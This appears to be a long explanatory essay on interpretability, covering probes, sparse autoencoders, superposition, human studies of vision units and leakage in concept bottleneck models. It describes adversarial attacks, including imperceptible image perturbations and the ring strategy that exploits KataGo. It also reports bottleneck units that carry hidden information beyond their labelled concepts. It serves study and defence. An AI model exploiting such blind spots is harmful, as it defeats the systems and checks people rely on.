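# Translating machine concepts into human ones when the machine knows less than we do and when it knows more

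## What it means to translate a machine concept into a human one

Interpretability is the branch of artificial intelligence research that studies what trained systems compute internally and tries to describe it in terms people can use. Most of these systems are neural networks, which pass numbers through layers of simple units and learn their behaviour from examples. Developers choose the training procedure but not the categories into which the finished network sorts its inputs, and they usually do not know what those categories are. Working out the categories and putting them into words is a kind of translation.

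Researchers developed much of the practice of translating machine concepts on systems whose categories people already had, such as image classifiers that tell birds from dogs. They now apply similar tools to programs that play chess and Go better than any person, and to scientific models that predict things no expert can. These systems may well use categories that no human language has a word for. A method's good record on familiar categories may not be evidence that it also works on unfamiliar ones. That depends on what the record measures, and a toy world of eight inputs is enough to show the difficulty.

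### The basic terms

A *concept* is a reusable way of sorting inputs that helps with some task. *Bridging the human–AI knowledge gap through concept discovery and transfer in AlphaZero* (Schut, Tomašev and colleagues, 2025) calls it a "unit of knowledge" and gives the example of a beak: someone who has grasped the concept can use it to pick out beaks on birds. A concept doesn't need a name. According to *Understanding AI from the Inside* (Barez, Wu and colleagues, 2026), a survey of the field, it must stay recognisable from one context to another but may have no natural human description. Some other definitions require that humans understand a concept, so they rule out by definition any concept that people lack. That seems a poor way to settle whether such concepts exist.

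When a network processes an input, each layer produces a list of numbers, called the layer's *activation* for that input. A photograph of a zebra might produce 512 numbers at some layer, and a photograph of a horse a different 512. Each list can be treated as a point in a 512-dimensional space, and most translation methods use the geometry of that space.

A *probe* is a small classifier that people train to read a human-labelled concept from activations. To find out whether a language model distinguishes nouns from other words, a researcher labels a few thousand words as noun or not noun, runs them through the model, and trains the probe to predict the label from the activation alone. The usual probe multiplies each number in the activation by a weight, adds up the results and compares the total with a threshold. If it does well on words outside its training set, the activations carry information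 about nouns. But Barez and colleagues stress that later layers may never use the information a probe can read.

The weights of a simple probe also define a direction in activation space, and a direction that stands for a concept is called a *concept vector*. AIhub's *#ICLR2022 invited talk round-up 2* (2022) explains the idea with stripes. Researchers pass pictures of striped things through an image classifier and obtain a direction for "striped". They can then test whether the network's prediction of "zebra" is sensitive to that direction. One method that needs little compute is to average the activations for striped pictures and subtract the average for the others. This assumes that concepts lie along straight lines, which is often roughly true and sometimes false. Some language models, for example, arrange the days of the week in a circle, which a single direction cannot capture.

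A *sparse autoencoder* is a second network that learns, without labels, to rewrite each activation as a sum of a few entries from a large dictionary of directions. In *Concept frustration*, Parisini, Soelistyo and colleagues (2026) write it in two parts. An encoder turns the activation a into feature strengths s(a) = ReLU(Wa + b), where ReLU replaces negative numbers with zero, and a decoder rebuilds the activation as s(a)D, where the rows of D are the dictionary entries. Training penalises the squared error of the rebuilt activation plus a multiple of the summed feature strengths, which drives most of the strengths to zero. For a photograph of a borzoi on a lawn, only a handful of the dictionary's thousands of entries might be active, including one that is also active for other photographs of borzois. That entry has no label until a person looks at those photographs and names it "borzoi".

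### Two overlapping circles

Been Kim, an interpretability researcher at Google DeepMind, pictures human and machine understanding as two overlapping spaces. AIhub reported an early version of this picture from a keynote in 2022. Schut and colleagues, including Kim, label what people know H and what machines know M. Shared concepts lie in the overlap, M∩H, human-only concepts in H−M, and machine-only concepts in M−H.

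Chess supplies examples of overlap. McGrath, Kapishnikov and colleagues (2022), in *Acquisition of chess knowledge in AlphaZero*, found many strong correspondences between human chess concepts and the internals of AlphaZero, a DeepMind program trained without human games. The standard illustration of M−H is move 37 in the second game of the 2016 Go match between DeepMind's AlphaGo and the champion Lee Sedol. Kim (2023), in the recorded talk *Alignment and Interpretability*, observes that players can perhaps explain the move in retrospect, over pages of detail, but do not know how to generalise it. An account of one move is not yet a concept, so nobody has shown that there was a general concept behind move 37, though it is plausible that there was one.

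For H−M, the concepts that humans have and machines lack, Kim describes values that people care about but machines have no vocabulary to express. The talk illustrates this with the Korean word *jeong*, an affection that grows slowly and is never romantic. Someone from another culture needs to learn a good deal about Korea before the word makes sense, so translation here means adding to what the listener knows.

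Drawing human and machine concepts as overlapping sets is useful, but the boundaries are less clear than the diagram suggests. In *We Can't Understand AI Using our Existing Vocabulary*, Hewitt, Geirhos and Kim (2025) expect that even concepts that seem shared would differ on careful inspection. Their example is the "sentiment neuron", a single unit in an OpenAI network whose activity tracked the sentiment of sentences in a standard collection reasonably well. They would rather call it sentiment-M, a machine concept with some overlap with the human one. If they are right, concepts are shared to varying degrees, and each claim of overlap needs a measure of how closely the concepts match.

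A rival diagram, in *Xeno-Interpretability* (Pierucci, Bracale Syrnikov and colleagues, 2026), puts the human region wholly inside the machine's. The paper applies it to large language models and treats the rest of the machine's region as a candidate for concepts no person has. But it defines the inner region as only those machine representations that people can relate to human concepts. That region is M∩H, so the diagram leaves out H−M, the concepts that people have and the machine lacks. The omission may do little harm for a language model trained on an enormous quantity of human writing. The diagram fails as a general picture, however, because a machine can easily be too crude to draw a distinction that people draw.

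Pierucci and colleagues also distinguish between having a word and having a concept, which the circles do not separate clearly. Russian speakers must choose between *goluboy* (lighter blue) and *siniy* (darker blue), where English has the broader "blue". English speakers can still see the difference, and can say "light blue" if they need to. People can therefore express a concept even if their language has no single word for it, so translation depends on whether some combination of available words will do.

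### Finding, naming and checking

To translate a machine concept, a method has to find a candidate inside the machine, name its content in terms a person can use, and check the name. *Open Problems in Mechanistic Interpretability* (Sharkey, Batson and colleagues, 2025) describes nearly the same sequence for reverse engineering of any kind: break the object into parts, form hypotheses about what the parts do, and test the hypotheses. The paper contrasts this with work that starts with human concepts and then looks for matching components. Sparse autoencoders fit the reverse-engineering order. Probing starts with the name, so it can only find concepts that already have one.

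Pierucci and colleagues argue that researchers might locate a representation, measure when it is active and show what happens when they alter it, all without being able to state what distinction it marks. In that case, researchers could find the representation reliably but would not have translated it into a human concept.

One part of checking a translation is testing whether the network uses the concept. In amnesic probing, researchers subtract from each activation h its component along a probe's direction w, leaving h − (h·w/‖w‖²)w. If the network then does worse at its task, it was relying on the deleted information. If it does just as well, the test is inconclusive, because the network may hold a second copy of the information elsewhere.

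The other question is whether the name fits, which requires the word and the activations to predict each other. Probe accuracy measures only how well the activations predict the word. A good translation also needs the word to predict the activations, so that a person who has only the word can tell what state the machine is in.

### Eight inputs and four words

Suppose the world contains eight equally common inputs, numbered 1 to 8. People have four words for them: A covers 1 and 2, B covers 3 and 4, C covers 5 and 6, and D covers 7 and 8. By combining these words with "or" and "not", people can describe 2⁴ = 16 different sets of inputs, including the empty set and the full set.

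Consider a machine coarser than this vocabulary. Its activation is 0 for inputs 1 to 4 and 1 for inputs 5 to 8. No single word matches either of its two concepts, but "A or B" and "C or D" state them exactly. A probe for A, on the other hand, is hopeless. Inputs 1, 2, 3 and 4 have identical activations, so every probe, however elaborate, must give all four the same answer. The best it can manage is six right out of eight, which a probe that always answers "no" achieves as well. Here every human word fails the probe test and the translation is perfect. (In a real network a failed probe is weaker evidence of absence, since the information may be present in a form too complicated for that probe to read.)

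A machine that sorts odd inputs from even ones also has only two concepts, so it is no more detailed than the coarse machine, but nobody can translate its concepts with these four words. Each human word covers one odd input and one even input. Any combination of words therefore includes both members of a pair or neither, and agrees with "odd" on exactly one of them. All 16 combinations are right on four of the eight inputs, which is no better than tossing a coin.

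People can sometimes notice from their own side that they lack a concept of this sort. Parisini and colleagues imagine a flatworlder who navigates by distance to the North Pole and distance to the South Pole and expects one to grow as the other shrinks. A dive into the ocean brings both poles closer, which makes no sense to the flatworlder without the concept of depth. The researchers built a score for such contradictions and ran 50 simulations each of a round and a flat Earth. The score was higher on the round Earth (p = 0.005) when it weighted directions in activation space by their relevance to the task, but an unweighted version did not separate the two (p = 0.118). Depth also exists on their flat Earth, but there it is unrelated to the two distances, so lacking the concept produces no contradiction to detect. The same is true of odd and even, which are unrelated to A, B, C and D.

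The last machine distinguishes all eight inputs, so its concepts are finer than the human ones. Let its activation be a list of eight numbers, with a 1 in the place of the current input and 0 everywhere else. A probe for A adds the first two numbers and is always right. Probes for B, C and D do equally well, so a research team could report perfect accuracy across the whole human vocabulary. But the closest word to the machine's concept {1} is A, which also covers input 2, so as a name for {1} it is right only half the time. The same is true of the best word for each of the other seven concepts. Raw agreement would not reveal the problem, because A agrees with {1} on seven of the eight inputs, which is no better than a label that never applies.

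Adding the word "odd" to the vocabulary would fix the translation, so that {1} becomes "A and odd", {2} becomes "A and not odd", and so on for all eight. We could not tell from the four perfect probe results that the vocabulary was missing a word.

The asymmetry is clear when we measure it in bits, where one bit is the uncertainty between two equally likely options. The four words carry two bits in all.

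| Machine | Uncertainty about the word, given the activation | Uncertainty about the activation, given the word |
|---|---|---|
| Coarse: {1–4}, {5–8} | 1 bit of 2 | 0 bits of 1 |
| Odd and even | 2 bits of 2 | 1 bit of 1 |
| Fine: all eight separate | 0 bits of 2 | 1 bit of 3 |

A probe tests the middle column, but whether people can say what the machine represents depends on the right-hand column. The coarse and fine machines rank in opposite order on the two columns. A successful probe therefore shows that the machine makes our distinctions, but not whether it also makes others.

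Barez and colleagues recommend a common safeguard, which is to train a second probe on random labels and subtract its accuracy from the accuracy on the real ones. On the fine machine, a probe can read any labelling of the eight inputs, so the difference is zero. The team would learn that its success with A was nothing special, but not which other labellings the machine uses. There are 2⁸ = 256 ways to mark off some of the inputs, and the four words can express 16 of them. Pierucci and colleagues argue more generally that the possible distinctions over a machine's internal states outnumber the descriptions people could ever write. Counting possibilities does not show that a trained network uses any of the other 240, and they accept that only experiments can settle that.

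## Why knowing less and knowing more are not two ends of one scale

In the world of eight inputs, how much a machine knew did not determine whether people could translate its concepts. A well-known picture in interpretability research, however, suggests that real networks all lie on one scale of strength, and that a network's position there more or less determines how easily people will understand it. If that is right, researchers can tell from a system's general ability whether to expect muddled, familiar or alien concepts.

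### Olah's curve

Chris Olah, an interpretability researcher, drew the picture for a talk in about 2017. Evan Hubinger, an AI safety researcher, published it in *Chris Olah's views on AGI safety* (2019), cautioning that the post was his own interpretation of what Olah believed.

The curve plots how interpretable a model is against how strong it is. Interpretability starts high because very simple models are easy to understand. In linear regression, for example, each input has a single coefficient, which is the amount the prediction changes when that input grows by one. Interpretability then falls for stronger models, whose concepts are confused, and rises again as models approach human performance and their concepts become crisp and familiar. Past human level it falls again, because the concepts are still crisp but people no longer share them.

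Olah attributes the valley to weak models lacking the capacity to express the concepts they need, so they fall back on a mixture of bad heuristics. A small network that cannot represent "dog" might combine brown fur, grass in the background and a pair of dark spots. This mixture tracks dogs only roughly and is more complicated to describe than the concept it replaces. The final decline is more speculative. Hubinger presents it as a hypothesis, and suspects it reflects the limits of an unaided human reader and might disappear if the reader had help from other AI systems.

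Olah later listed the observations behind the curve, all of them about image classifiers, in a reply to an online post, *Is the "Valley of Confused Abstractions" real?* On MNIST, a set of small pictures of handwritten digits, a model with no hidden layer is easy to understand, but one with a single hidden layer is very hard. Large convolutional networks, which slide small pattern detectors across the picture, are perhaps slightly easier. AlexNet, from 2012, is noticeably more interpretable, and InceptionV1, from 2014, is more interpretable still. Researchers also first tried to label units one by one in early classifiers like these.

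In the same reply, Olah asked people not to take the graph too seriously, because it was a vague intuition and the observations were neither rigorous nor systematic. Olah gave other explanations for the observations. One is overfitting, where a network learns the quirks of its training examples. ImageNet, the large photograph collection used for AlexNet and InceptionV1, is harder to overfit than MNIST, so the clearer concepts may come from the data rather than the strength of the models. Another is that the trend is specific to vision, or even to the models Olah was studying. The last is superposition, which matters for almost everything that follows.

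### Superposition

*Verifying the Linear Representation Hypothesis* (Chiaburu, Motzkus and colleagues, 2026) describes *superposition* as a network representing more features than it has neurons, using directions that are not at right angles to each other. Suppose a layer has two neurons but must represent three concepts: stripes, wheels and snow. It can place them 120 degrees apart, with stripes at (1, 0), wheels at (−0.5, 0.87) and snow at (−0.5, −0.87).

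A probe for each concept can use that concept's direction as its weights. A picture with only stripes has the activation (1, 0). The probes give 1 for stripes and −0.5 for both wheels and snow, so a threshold at zero picks out the right concept. If stripes and wheels appear together, their probes each give 0.5 and the snow probe gives −1, so the same threshold still works. If all three appear, the directions cancel out to (0, 0), which is also the activation for a picture with none of them. The scheme can reliably represent three concepts in two dimensions as long as all three seldom occur together.

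All three concepts in this network are crisp, but its neurons look muddled when examined one at a time. The first neuron responds to all three concepts: its activation rises for stripes and falls for the other two. Researchers call a neuron that responds to several unrelated things *polysemantic*.

Superposition offers a different explanation of the valley. A network's features might look confused because it has packed good concepts tightly, and a larger network's features might look clearer because it has more room. Olah also suggested that overfitting and superposition could reinforce each other. An overfitted feature detects a very specific case, so it is rarely active, and rarely active features are the easiest to pack. Olah suspected that several explanations were partly right, and that superposition was the main one in language models.

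An experiment with a small language model supports the idea that legibility depends on how a network stores its concepts. *Sparse Transformer* (2026) measured how interpretable neurons are with an automated score that tracks human judgements, where guessing earns 0.5. The ordinary model scored 0.565, and a much wider version scored 0.667. An equally wide sparse version, in which only the most active neurons could fire, scored 0.866. Its neurons included one for planning verbs such as "brainstorm" and one for loud noises. The sparse model also scored 43% higher than an ordinary model with the same prediction error. Two models can evidently predict text equally well and still differ greatly in how readable their neurons are, so legibility cannot depend on a model's strength alone.

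### Does interpretability follow strength?

*Is the "Valley of Confused Abstractions" real?* records an objection to the curve from Neel Nanda, another interpretability researcher. Language models use an architecture called the transformer, and single-layer transformers are easier to interpret than large ones. Tiny image models, by contrast, are really hard to interpret. Nanda concluded that images and language need different diagrams.

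The post's author replied that the curve could accommodate this, since one-layer transformers might belong on the high stretch at the far left and today's large models might still be in the valley. But this reply would fit almost any result. Unless we can say in advance where a model sits on the horizontal axis, we can always place a hard-to-read model in the valley or beyond the peak, and an easy-to-read model at either high point. A commenter more usefully suggested plotting the amount of a model's capability that people can explain. People may understand nearly everything a tiny transformer does, but it does very little. As models get stronger, the amount people can explain could therefore rise even as the share they can explain falls.

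The best experimental evidence comes from vision, where the curve started. In *Scale Alone Does not Improve Mechanistic Interpretability in Vision Models*, Zimmermann, Klein and Brendel (2023) asked people to interpret units (neurons or convolutional channels) from nine image classifiers. The models ranged from GoogLeNet (also called InceptionV1), with 6.8 million parameters, to ConvNeXt-B, with 89 million. Some were trained on about 1 million images and others on 400 million.

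The researchers drew 84 units at random from each model. In each trial, a participant saw nine images that activated a unit strongly and nine that activated it weakly. The participant then picked which of two new photographs they thought would activate the unit more, so guessing would be right half the time. Thirty people judged each unit. More than 1,900 participants gave over 130,000 responses, of which about 76,000 passed the quality checks.

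When the examples were real photographs, people were right about 80% of the time for every model, and most of the differences between models were not statistically significant. ConvNeXt and the vision transformer, the newest designs, did slightly worse than GoogLeNet, the oldest. The models' accuracy on ImageNet ranged from about 60% to 85%, but interpretability did not rise with accuracy. Models whose decisions were more like human decisions were no easier to interpret either.

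Even the 80% overstates how well people understood the models' units, because the two test photographs were the most extreme in the whole collection. For two of the models, the researchers repeated the task with slightly less extreme photographs, from the 99th percentile of activation. Performance fell sharply, and with computer-generated examples in place of photographs it came close to chance. People had learned to recognise the images that activate a unit most strongly, but not to predict its behaviour in general.

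In a follow-up, *Measuring Per-Unit Interpretability at Scale Without Humans* (2024), Zimmermann, Klindt and Brendel replaced the human participants with an image-similarity program, which chose the test photograph that looked more like the strongly activating examples. Its scores correlated with the human ones at 0.98 across models and 0.80 across units. They then used it to score more than 70 million units in 835 models, which they estimate would have cost over a billion dollars with human participants. GoogLeNet was the most interpretable model, and more accurate classifiers tended to be less interpretable, with a correlation of about −0.5.

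This is unlikely to be the far side of Olah's curve, where concepts turn alien, because human level would then have to lie at a classifier from 2014. The same study tracked one network through 100 passes over its training data. The network's interpretability score peaked at about 0.93 after the first pass, then declined while its accuracy improved. Zimmermann and colleagues suggest that networks start with simple detectors, for colours and basic shapes, and later replace them with complex ones. If so, the most readable stage comes when the network knows very little. That conflicts with a peak near human level, but it is compatible with individual concepts getting harder to read as they become more elaborate.

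The most recent human study questions the 2023 study's method but not its main conclusion. Colin, Goetschalckx and colleagues (2026), in *Capability ≠ Interpretability*, suspected that people could choose the right photograph by elimination. They repeated the task but replaced the strongly activating examples with ones from the middle of the range, which give almost no information about the unit. Participants should have dropped to 50%, but they scored 60.0% on a network called ResNet-50 and 53.6% on a vision transformer. In the original experiment, ResNet-50 scored higher than the transformer, 83% to 80%. Measured from these new baselines, the order reverses, with the transformer about 27 points above its baseline and ResNet-50 23 points above its own.

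Colin and colleagues therefore designed tasks that participants could not solve by eliminating a wrong answer. They used sparse autoencoders to extract features from six vision transformers, so that superposition would distort the comparison less. Participants either clicked where they expected a feature to be active in a new image or described the feature in words. They analysed about 13,400 responses from 377 people. On the clicking task, where chance is 50, features from a conventional classifier trained on labelled images scored 86. Features from four general-purpose models of similar size scored between 71 and 79.7.

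Interpretability did not correlate significantly with performance on any of the three visual tasks, but with only six models, the test could easily miss a real relationship. The estimated correlation between clicking scores and ImageNet accuracy was −0.48, close to the figure from the 835-model study, so the two results may be consistent. Neither supports the idea that stronger vision models are easier to interpret. Whether a feature's activity was concentrated in a small part of the image predicted interpretability much better (0.91).

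Colin and colleagues mention that the general-purpose models may have developed "superhuman" features, which are useful for the task but hard for people to make sense of. Their data can't establish this, because a confused feature would also be hard to point to and describe. We can't tell from a low score whether the machine has a poor concept or a good one that we lack. Participants' confidence is not much of a guide either, since they were most confident in their descriptions for DINOv2, the model with the lowest clicking score.

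There may not even be a single quantity for the curve to plot. Chiaburu and colleagues compared several standard interpretability measures for sparse autoencoder features in vision models. The measures did not correlate with each other or with an automated score that the team had checked against human participants.

### Invisible patterns in modest classifiers

A deeper problem with the horizontal axis is that a system can be behind people in general and ahead of them on a particular concept. Ordinary image classifiers are an example. Changes to a photograph that are too small for people to notice can make a classifier give the wrong answer. In *Adversarial Examples Are Not Bugs, They Are Features* (2019), Ilyas and colleagues proposed that these changes alter patterns that really do predict the right answer, whereas the usual view had been that the errors were a sort of malfunction.

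To test this, they altered photographs slightly so that a trained classifier would assign each one to a different class. If the classifier now took a picture of a dog for a cat, they labeled the picture "cat". They then trained a new classifier on these pictures. To a person, the labels look wrong, but the new classifier did much better than chance on unaltered photographs with correct labels. The faint patterns added to the dog pictures must have carried information about real cats, since nothing else in those pictures connected them with the label.

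Ilyas and colleagues call these patterns *non-robust features*, because a small change to the image can reverse them. Some may be accidents of how people assembled the photographs and be useless elsewhere. But they help to sort new photographs from the same source, so they count as concepts in the sense used here, and people don't have them. The classifiers that use them are far worse than people at understanding a scene. On Olah's curve, these classifiers should hold muddled or, at best, clear versions of human concepts, but at least some of their concepts are machine-only.

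Changing the training can shift this balance. Zimmermann and colleagues tested a version of ResNet-50 trained to resist small changes in the image. Computer-generated examples helped people interpret its units significantly more than they did for the ordinary ResNet-50, although real photographs helped even more. A plausible reason is that the resistant network relies less on patterns that people can't see. The two networks have the same architecture, so size cannot explain the difference.

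### Encircled groups in Go

Go provides the opposite case, a machine that is far better than people overall but gets wrong something amateurs find easy. Players take turns placing stones on a grid, and a connected group is captured when the opponent fills every empty point next to it. KataGo, the strongest open-source Go program, combines a neural network with a search through possible continuations. Researchers measure the amount of search in visits per move. *Adversarial Policies Beat Superhuman Go AIs* (Wang, Gleave and colleagues, 2022) estimates that KataGo is already much stronger than the best human players at 4,096 visits.

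Researchers trained a second program purely to beat the Go program KataGo. The project's website, *Adversarial policies in Go*, explains the resulting strategy. The attacker builds a small group of stones, lets KataGo surround it with a ring of stones, and then surrounds the ring. KataGo has many opportunities to save the ring but doesn't take them. It typically estimates its chance of winning at above 99% for most of the game, often until one move before the attacker captures the ring.

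The attacker won 97.3% of 1,000 games at 4,096 visits. At ten million visits, which can take over an hour per move, it still won 72% of 50 games. One of the researchers, a Go expert, learned the strategy from the game records and won more than 90% of games against a top-ranked KataGo bot on a public server. The same player also won after giving the bot a nine-stone head start, an advantage with which a human professional would almost never lose.

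KataGo seems to have only part of the concept of an encircled group. It registers something about the ring, but it does not reliably link the ring to the danger of capture, and the concept is useful to a player because of that link. Wang and colleagues compared KataGo's activations on two positions that differed by one stone, so that the ring was complete in one and open in the other. A few channels at layer 26 differed clearly, so a probe might be able to read the ring. Tseng, McLean and colleagues (2024) write in *Can Go AIs Be Adversarially Robust?* that leading Go programs fail to represent cyclic shapes, a feature that amateurs easily learn. Given the difference in activations, this is probably a little too strong.

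In December 2022, KataGo's developers began to repair the weakness by starting a small fraction of its training games from positions with such rings. The original attacker then almost never won, but retrained attackers succeeded again. In the table, the results for networks from 2022 to May 2023 come from Wang and colleagues, and the rest come from Tseng and colleagues. The 27% figure comes from *Beyond the Board*, in which the research organisation FAR.AI describes the later work.

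| KataGo network | Visits per move | Games won by the attacker |
|---|---|---|
| 2022, before repairs | 4,096 | 97% |
| May 2023, repaired | 4,096 | 47% |
| December 2023, repaired further | 4,096 | 65% |
| December 2023, repaired further | 65,536 | 27% |
| May 2024, with newer attacks in its training | 65,536 | 56% |
| Separate version after nine rounds of attack and repair | 65,536 | 42% |

The table shows that attackers could still beat KataGo after each repair, but it does not show that the repairs made KataGo worse, because the attackers differ from row to row. Tseng and colleagues also trained a new attacker against the version with nine rounds of repair, using less than 5% of the defender's computing budget. It won 81% of games at 512 visits, again with a ring. They then built a Go program on a vision transformer instead of the usual convolutional network, and the attack worked on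 that too. They suspect the cause is self-play training, in which a program meets only opponents with the same blind spot.

It is less clear whether KataGo was still exploitable in 2025 and 2026. *A Study of Solving Life-and-Death Problems in Go Using Relevance-Zone Based Solvers* (2025) still lists it as exploitable, but relies on the earlier attacks and reports no new one. KataGo has continued to train since May 2024, and there seems to be no published test of its 2026 networks. They may be safer, but it would be premature to call the weakness fixed, given what happened to the earlier repairs.

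The online essay *There are (probably) no superhuman Go AIs* counts KataGo's weakness to ring attacks as evidence against the natural abstraction hypothesis, the idea that different learners tend to arrive at the same concepts because the world favours them. The essay leaves two possibilities open. KataGo may almost have the human concept, with one or two bugs that more training could remove, or it may have many errors, of which this is just the first found. The evidence so far is mixed. Most of the reliable attacks are variations on the ring, and people find all the variations about equally easy to defend against, while KataGo's defence against one does not carry over smoothly to the next. This suggests a single concept that KataGo has learned badly. But Tseng and colleagues also found an unrelated attack, in which KataGo needlessly gives away two stones. This attack won 91% of games against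 the December 2023 network at 512 visits, though it worked less well against deeper search.

Other programs, like KataGo, mix strengths with weaknesses. ELF OpenGo won all 20 of its games against four leading professionals, yet it often mishandled ladders, the zigzag chases across the board that beginners learn early. One chess transformer is strong at ordinary chess but weak at Chess960, where the back-rank pieces start in shuffled positions.

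### Comparing concept by concept

Even skill at Go does not form a single scale here. KataGo beats professionals, and the attacking program beats KataGo but is a poor player in general. Tony Wang, a Go novice who helped create the attacking program, beat it convincingly, according to *Human games* on the project's website. No rating system could put these players in an order that fits all the results.

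The same is true of concepts. One party knows more than another in every respect only if it has all the other's concepts and some extra ones. If each has a concept that the other lacks, we can't say which knows more until we specify a concept. An image classifier can be worse than we are at recognizing what a scene depicts but better at detecting faint pixel patterns. KataGo can judge the value of most positions better than we do and still misjudge rings that we understand. Olah's curve might still describe how a single concept develops as models improve, but we can't use a model's overall strength to decide what kind of concept we are looking at.

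When a stronger machine disagrees with an expert, in most Go positions its evaluation probably reflects something the expert missed. But KataGo's estimate of a 99% chance of winning in a lost position was wrong, and a researcher who assumed it was right would look for a machine-only concept to explain an error.

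## Concept bottleneck models, which are given a human vocabulary

Researchers who study a Go engine have to work out which concepts it uses, and they can mistake an error for an insight. A *concept bottleneck model* seems to avoid this problem. Its designers choose a list of human concepts before training, and the model must predict those concepts first and then compute its answer from them alone. One unit might be labeled "bone spur" from the start, so nobody has to search for that concept, and translation should be easier than in other models.

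### From picture to concepts to answer

Systems for recognising faces and animals used this design in 2009, but ordinary neural networks soon became more accurate. Koh, Nguyen and colleagues revived it in *Concept Bottleneck Models* (2020). They resized one layer of an ordinary network to have one unit per concept, and added a training penalty whenever a unit's output differed from the human label for its concept.

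A concept bottleneck model has two parts. The first, g, turns an input x into a list of concept values, and the second, f, turns that list into an answer, so the whole prediction is f(g(x)). In the medical example, x is a knee X-ray and the list has ten entries, including bone spurs and narrowing of the joint space. f uses these ten numbers to predict how severe the patient's arthritis is on a scale from 0 to 3. Radiologists grade arthritis from the same signs, so the vocabulary suits the task unusually well. The other example uses 11,788 photographs of 200 bird species and a list of 112 yes-or-no attributes, such as wing colours and beak shapes.

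The researchers compared several ways to train the two parts. Joint training minimises the error in the answer plus λ times the error in the concepts, so a small λ puts most of the weight on the answer.

| Model | What the second part learns from | Knee error (0–3 scale) | Birds misidentified |
|---|---|---|---|
| Independent | The true concepts | 0.435 | 24.0% |
| Sequential | The output of a finished first part | 0.418 | 24.3% |
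| Joint | The output of a first part that is still learning | 0.418 | 19.9% |
| Ordinary network | No concepts | 0.441 | 17.5% |

The human vocabulary did not reduce accuracy on the knee task. It reduced accuracy somewhat on the bird task, but joint training recovered most of the loss. The bottleneck models also predicted the concepts more accurately than probes trained on the ordinary network, with an average error of 3% against 9% for the bird attributes. The vocabulary also reduced errors caused by misleading backgrounds. When Koh and colleagues placed each species against one kind of background for training and a different kind for testing, the ordinary network misidentified 63% of the birds and the jointly trained bottleneck model 48%.

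Concept bottleneck models were attractive mainly because a person could correct them. Suppose a model reports a bone spur, but a radiologist can see that the mark is a flaw in the image. The radiologist replaces that one number with the right value, and f computes a new grade. In a simulation that took the right values from the dataset's labels, correcting two concepts reduced the knee error from above 0.4 to about 0.3. Correcting bird attributes also helped, although a large improvement required correcting several groups of them. The bird result is somewhat optimistic, because the simulated expert never made a mistake and the dataset gave every bird of a species the same attributes.

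By contrast, one knee model, trained jointly with λ = 0.01, had slightly higher error when the researchers replaced its concept values with the true ones. Its second part had learned to rely on information in the predicted values other than the concepts they were named after.

### How a named number can carry something else

Training penalises a unit if people can't read its concept from its value, but not for carrying other information as well. Almudévar, Hernández-Lobato and Ortega (2025) point out in *There Was Never a Bottleneck in Concept Bottleneck Models* that a unit could in the worst case encode the entire input and still satisfy the training objective. The same thing happened with the finest machine in the world of eight inputs, where the activation predicted the word perfectly but the word did not predict the activation.

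*Leakage* is information carried by a predicted concept beyond what its human name says. The usual formal condition uses mutual information, written I(A; B), which is the number of bits by which learning A reduces our uncertainty about B on average. If C is the true value of a concept, Ĉ the model's prediction of it and Y the answer, the concept leaks information about the answer when

I(Ĉ; Y) > I(C; Y).

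Suppose a model sees four equally common kinds of picture: a striped finch, a striped sparrow, a plain finch and a plain sparrow. Knowing whether a bird has stripes doesn't help predict its species, so I(C; Y) = 0. Suppose the model's scores for "striped" are 0.9, 0.8, 0.2 and 0.1, respectively. Rounding these scores gives the right answer about stripes every time. But each score occurs for only one kind of picture, so the second part of the model can determine the species from the score, and I(Ĉ; Y) is one bit. The model can then identify every bird's species correctly while appearing to reason from stripes.

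In *Towards Learning to Explain with Concept Bottleneck Models* (2022), Lockhart, Marchesotti and colleagues built a dataset of this type, with one easy concept that was useless for the task. A classifier that used the predicted concept scores got 86% of the answers right. When the researchers rounded the scores to yes or no, its accuracy fell to 50%, which is chance.

### Odd and even without the useful digits

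Mahinpei, Clark and colleagues (2021) give the best-known demonstration in *Promises and Pitfalls of Black-Box Concept Learning Models*. They trained a bottleneck model to tell odd MNIST digits from even ones using two concepts, "is a 4" and "is a 5". They removed every 4 and 5 from the training and test pictures and kept equal numbers of odd and even digits. Both concepts were therefore false for every picture, so anyone who relied on their true values would be right half the time.

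The researchers trained the first part before introducing the odd-or-even task, so its training did not reward storing information about that task. The second part then predicted odd or even from two probabilities and was right 69% of the time.

This was possible because the first part outputs a probability that depends on how far a picture lies from the network's boundary around 4s, so different kinds of "not a 4" get slightly different values. The "is a 4" and "is a 5" outputs both correlated with a picture's position along the direction in which the pictures varied most (−0.72 and −0.67). That position is enough to predict odd or even with 86% accuracy, and the two outputs passed on an approximate version of it even though none of the pictures showed a 4 or a 5.

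Lockhart and colleagues reran the test with 3 and 4 as the missing digits and got 67% accuracy with raw probabilities and about 50% with rounded ones. When they left the 3s and 4s in, raw probabilities gave 64% and rounded ones gave 60%. The 60% is expected, because a model that recognises 3s and 4s is certain about a fifth of the digits and has to guess the rest. So leakage persists when the concepts are real and relevant, but in this case it adds only about four points. The 69% result proves that leakage can happen without any incentive, but it shouldn't be taken as a typical amount.

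Mahinpei and colleagues then used concepts with no meaning. They divided a set of pictures of the digits 0, 1, 6 and 7 with random boundaries and, for each boundary, treated the side a picture fell on as a concept. With 100 such concepts, a model using raw scores told odd digits from even ones with 92% accuracy, and one using rounded scores still reached 78%.

Whether the 78% counts as leakage depends on the definition. If a rounded prediction always matches its label, it contains the same information as the label, so by the condition above it leaks nothing. But 100 random boundaries don't explain why a digit is odd. A model can have accurate concepts, accurate answers and no leakage even if its concepts aren't the ones that matter for the task. In this experiment the list of concepts was long enough to describe the pictures indirectly, and a long list of sensible human attributes could do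 the same.

Leakage is harder to avoid when the list lacks a concept that the task needs. Mahinpei and colleagues made a small dataset with three independent yes-or-no concepts, where the answer is "yes" if at least two of them are true. They gave the model labels for only two of the concepts. These two determine the answer when they agree, but when they disagree, it depends on the third. A model that used only these two concepts should therefore be right 75% of the time. The jointly trained bottleneck model exceeded 90% because it had stored information about the third concept in the two units named after the others.

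To try to solve this, the researchers gave the model a spare, unnamed unit that could represent the missing third concept. The spare unit did not reliably learn that concept, and the named units still carried information about it.

### Measuring the leak

Checking whether a bottleneck model's concepts are accurate can miss leakage entirely. In *Leakage and Interpretability in Concept-Based Models*, Parisini, Chakraborti and colleagues (2025) trained two models on computer-generated pictures of simple shapes. The models differed only in λ, and both got every concept and every answer right. When the researchers replaced the predicted concept values with the true ones, one model stayed at 100% accuracy and the other lost 67 percentage points. The second model's concepts had been correct after rounding, so the replacement changed only the decimals, which most of its performance depended on.

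Their measure for a single concept is the excess information it carries about the answer, as a share of the total uncertainty H(Y):

CTL = max(0, [I(Ĉ; Y) − I(C; Y)] / H(Y)).

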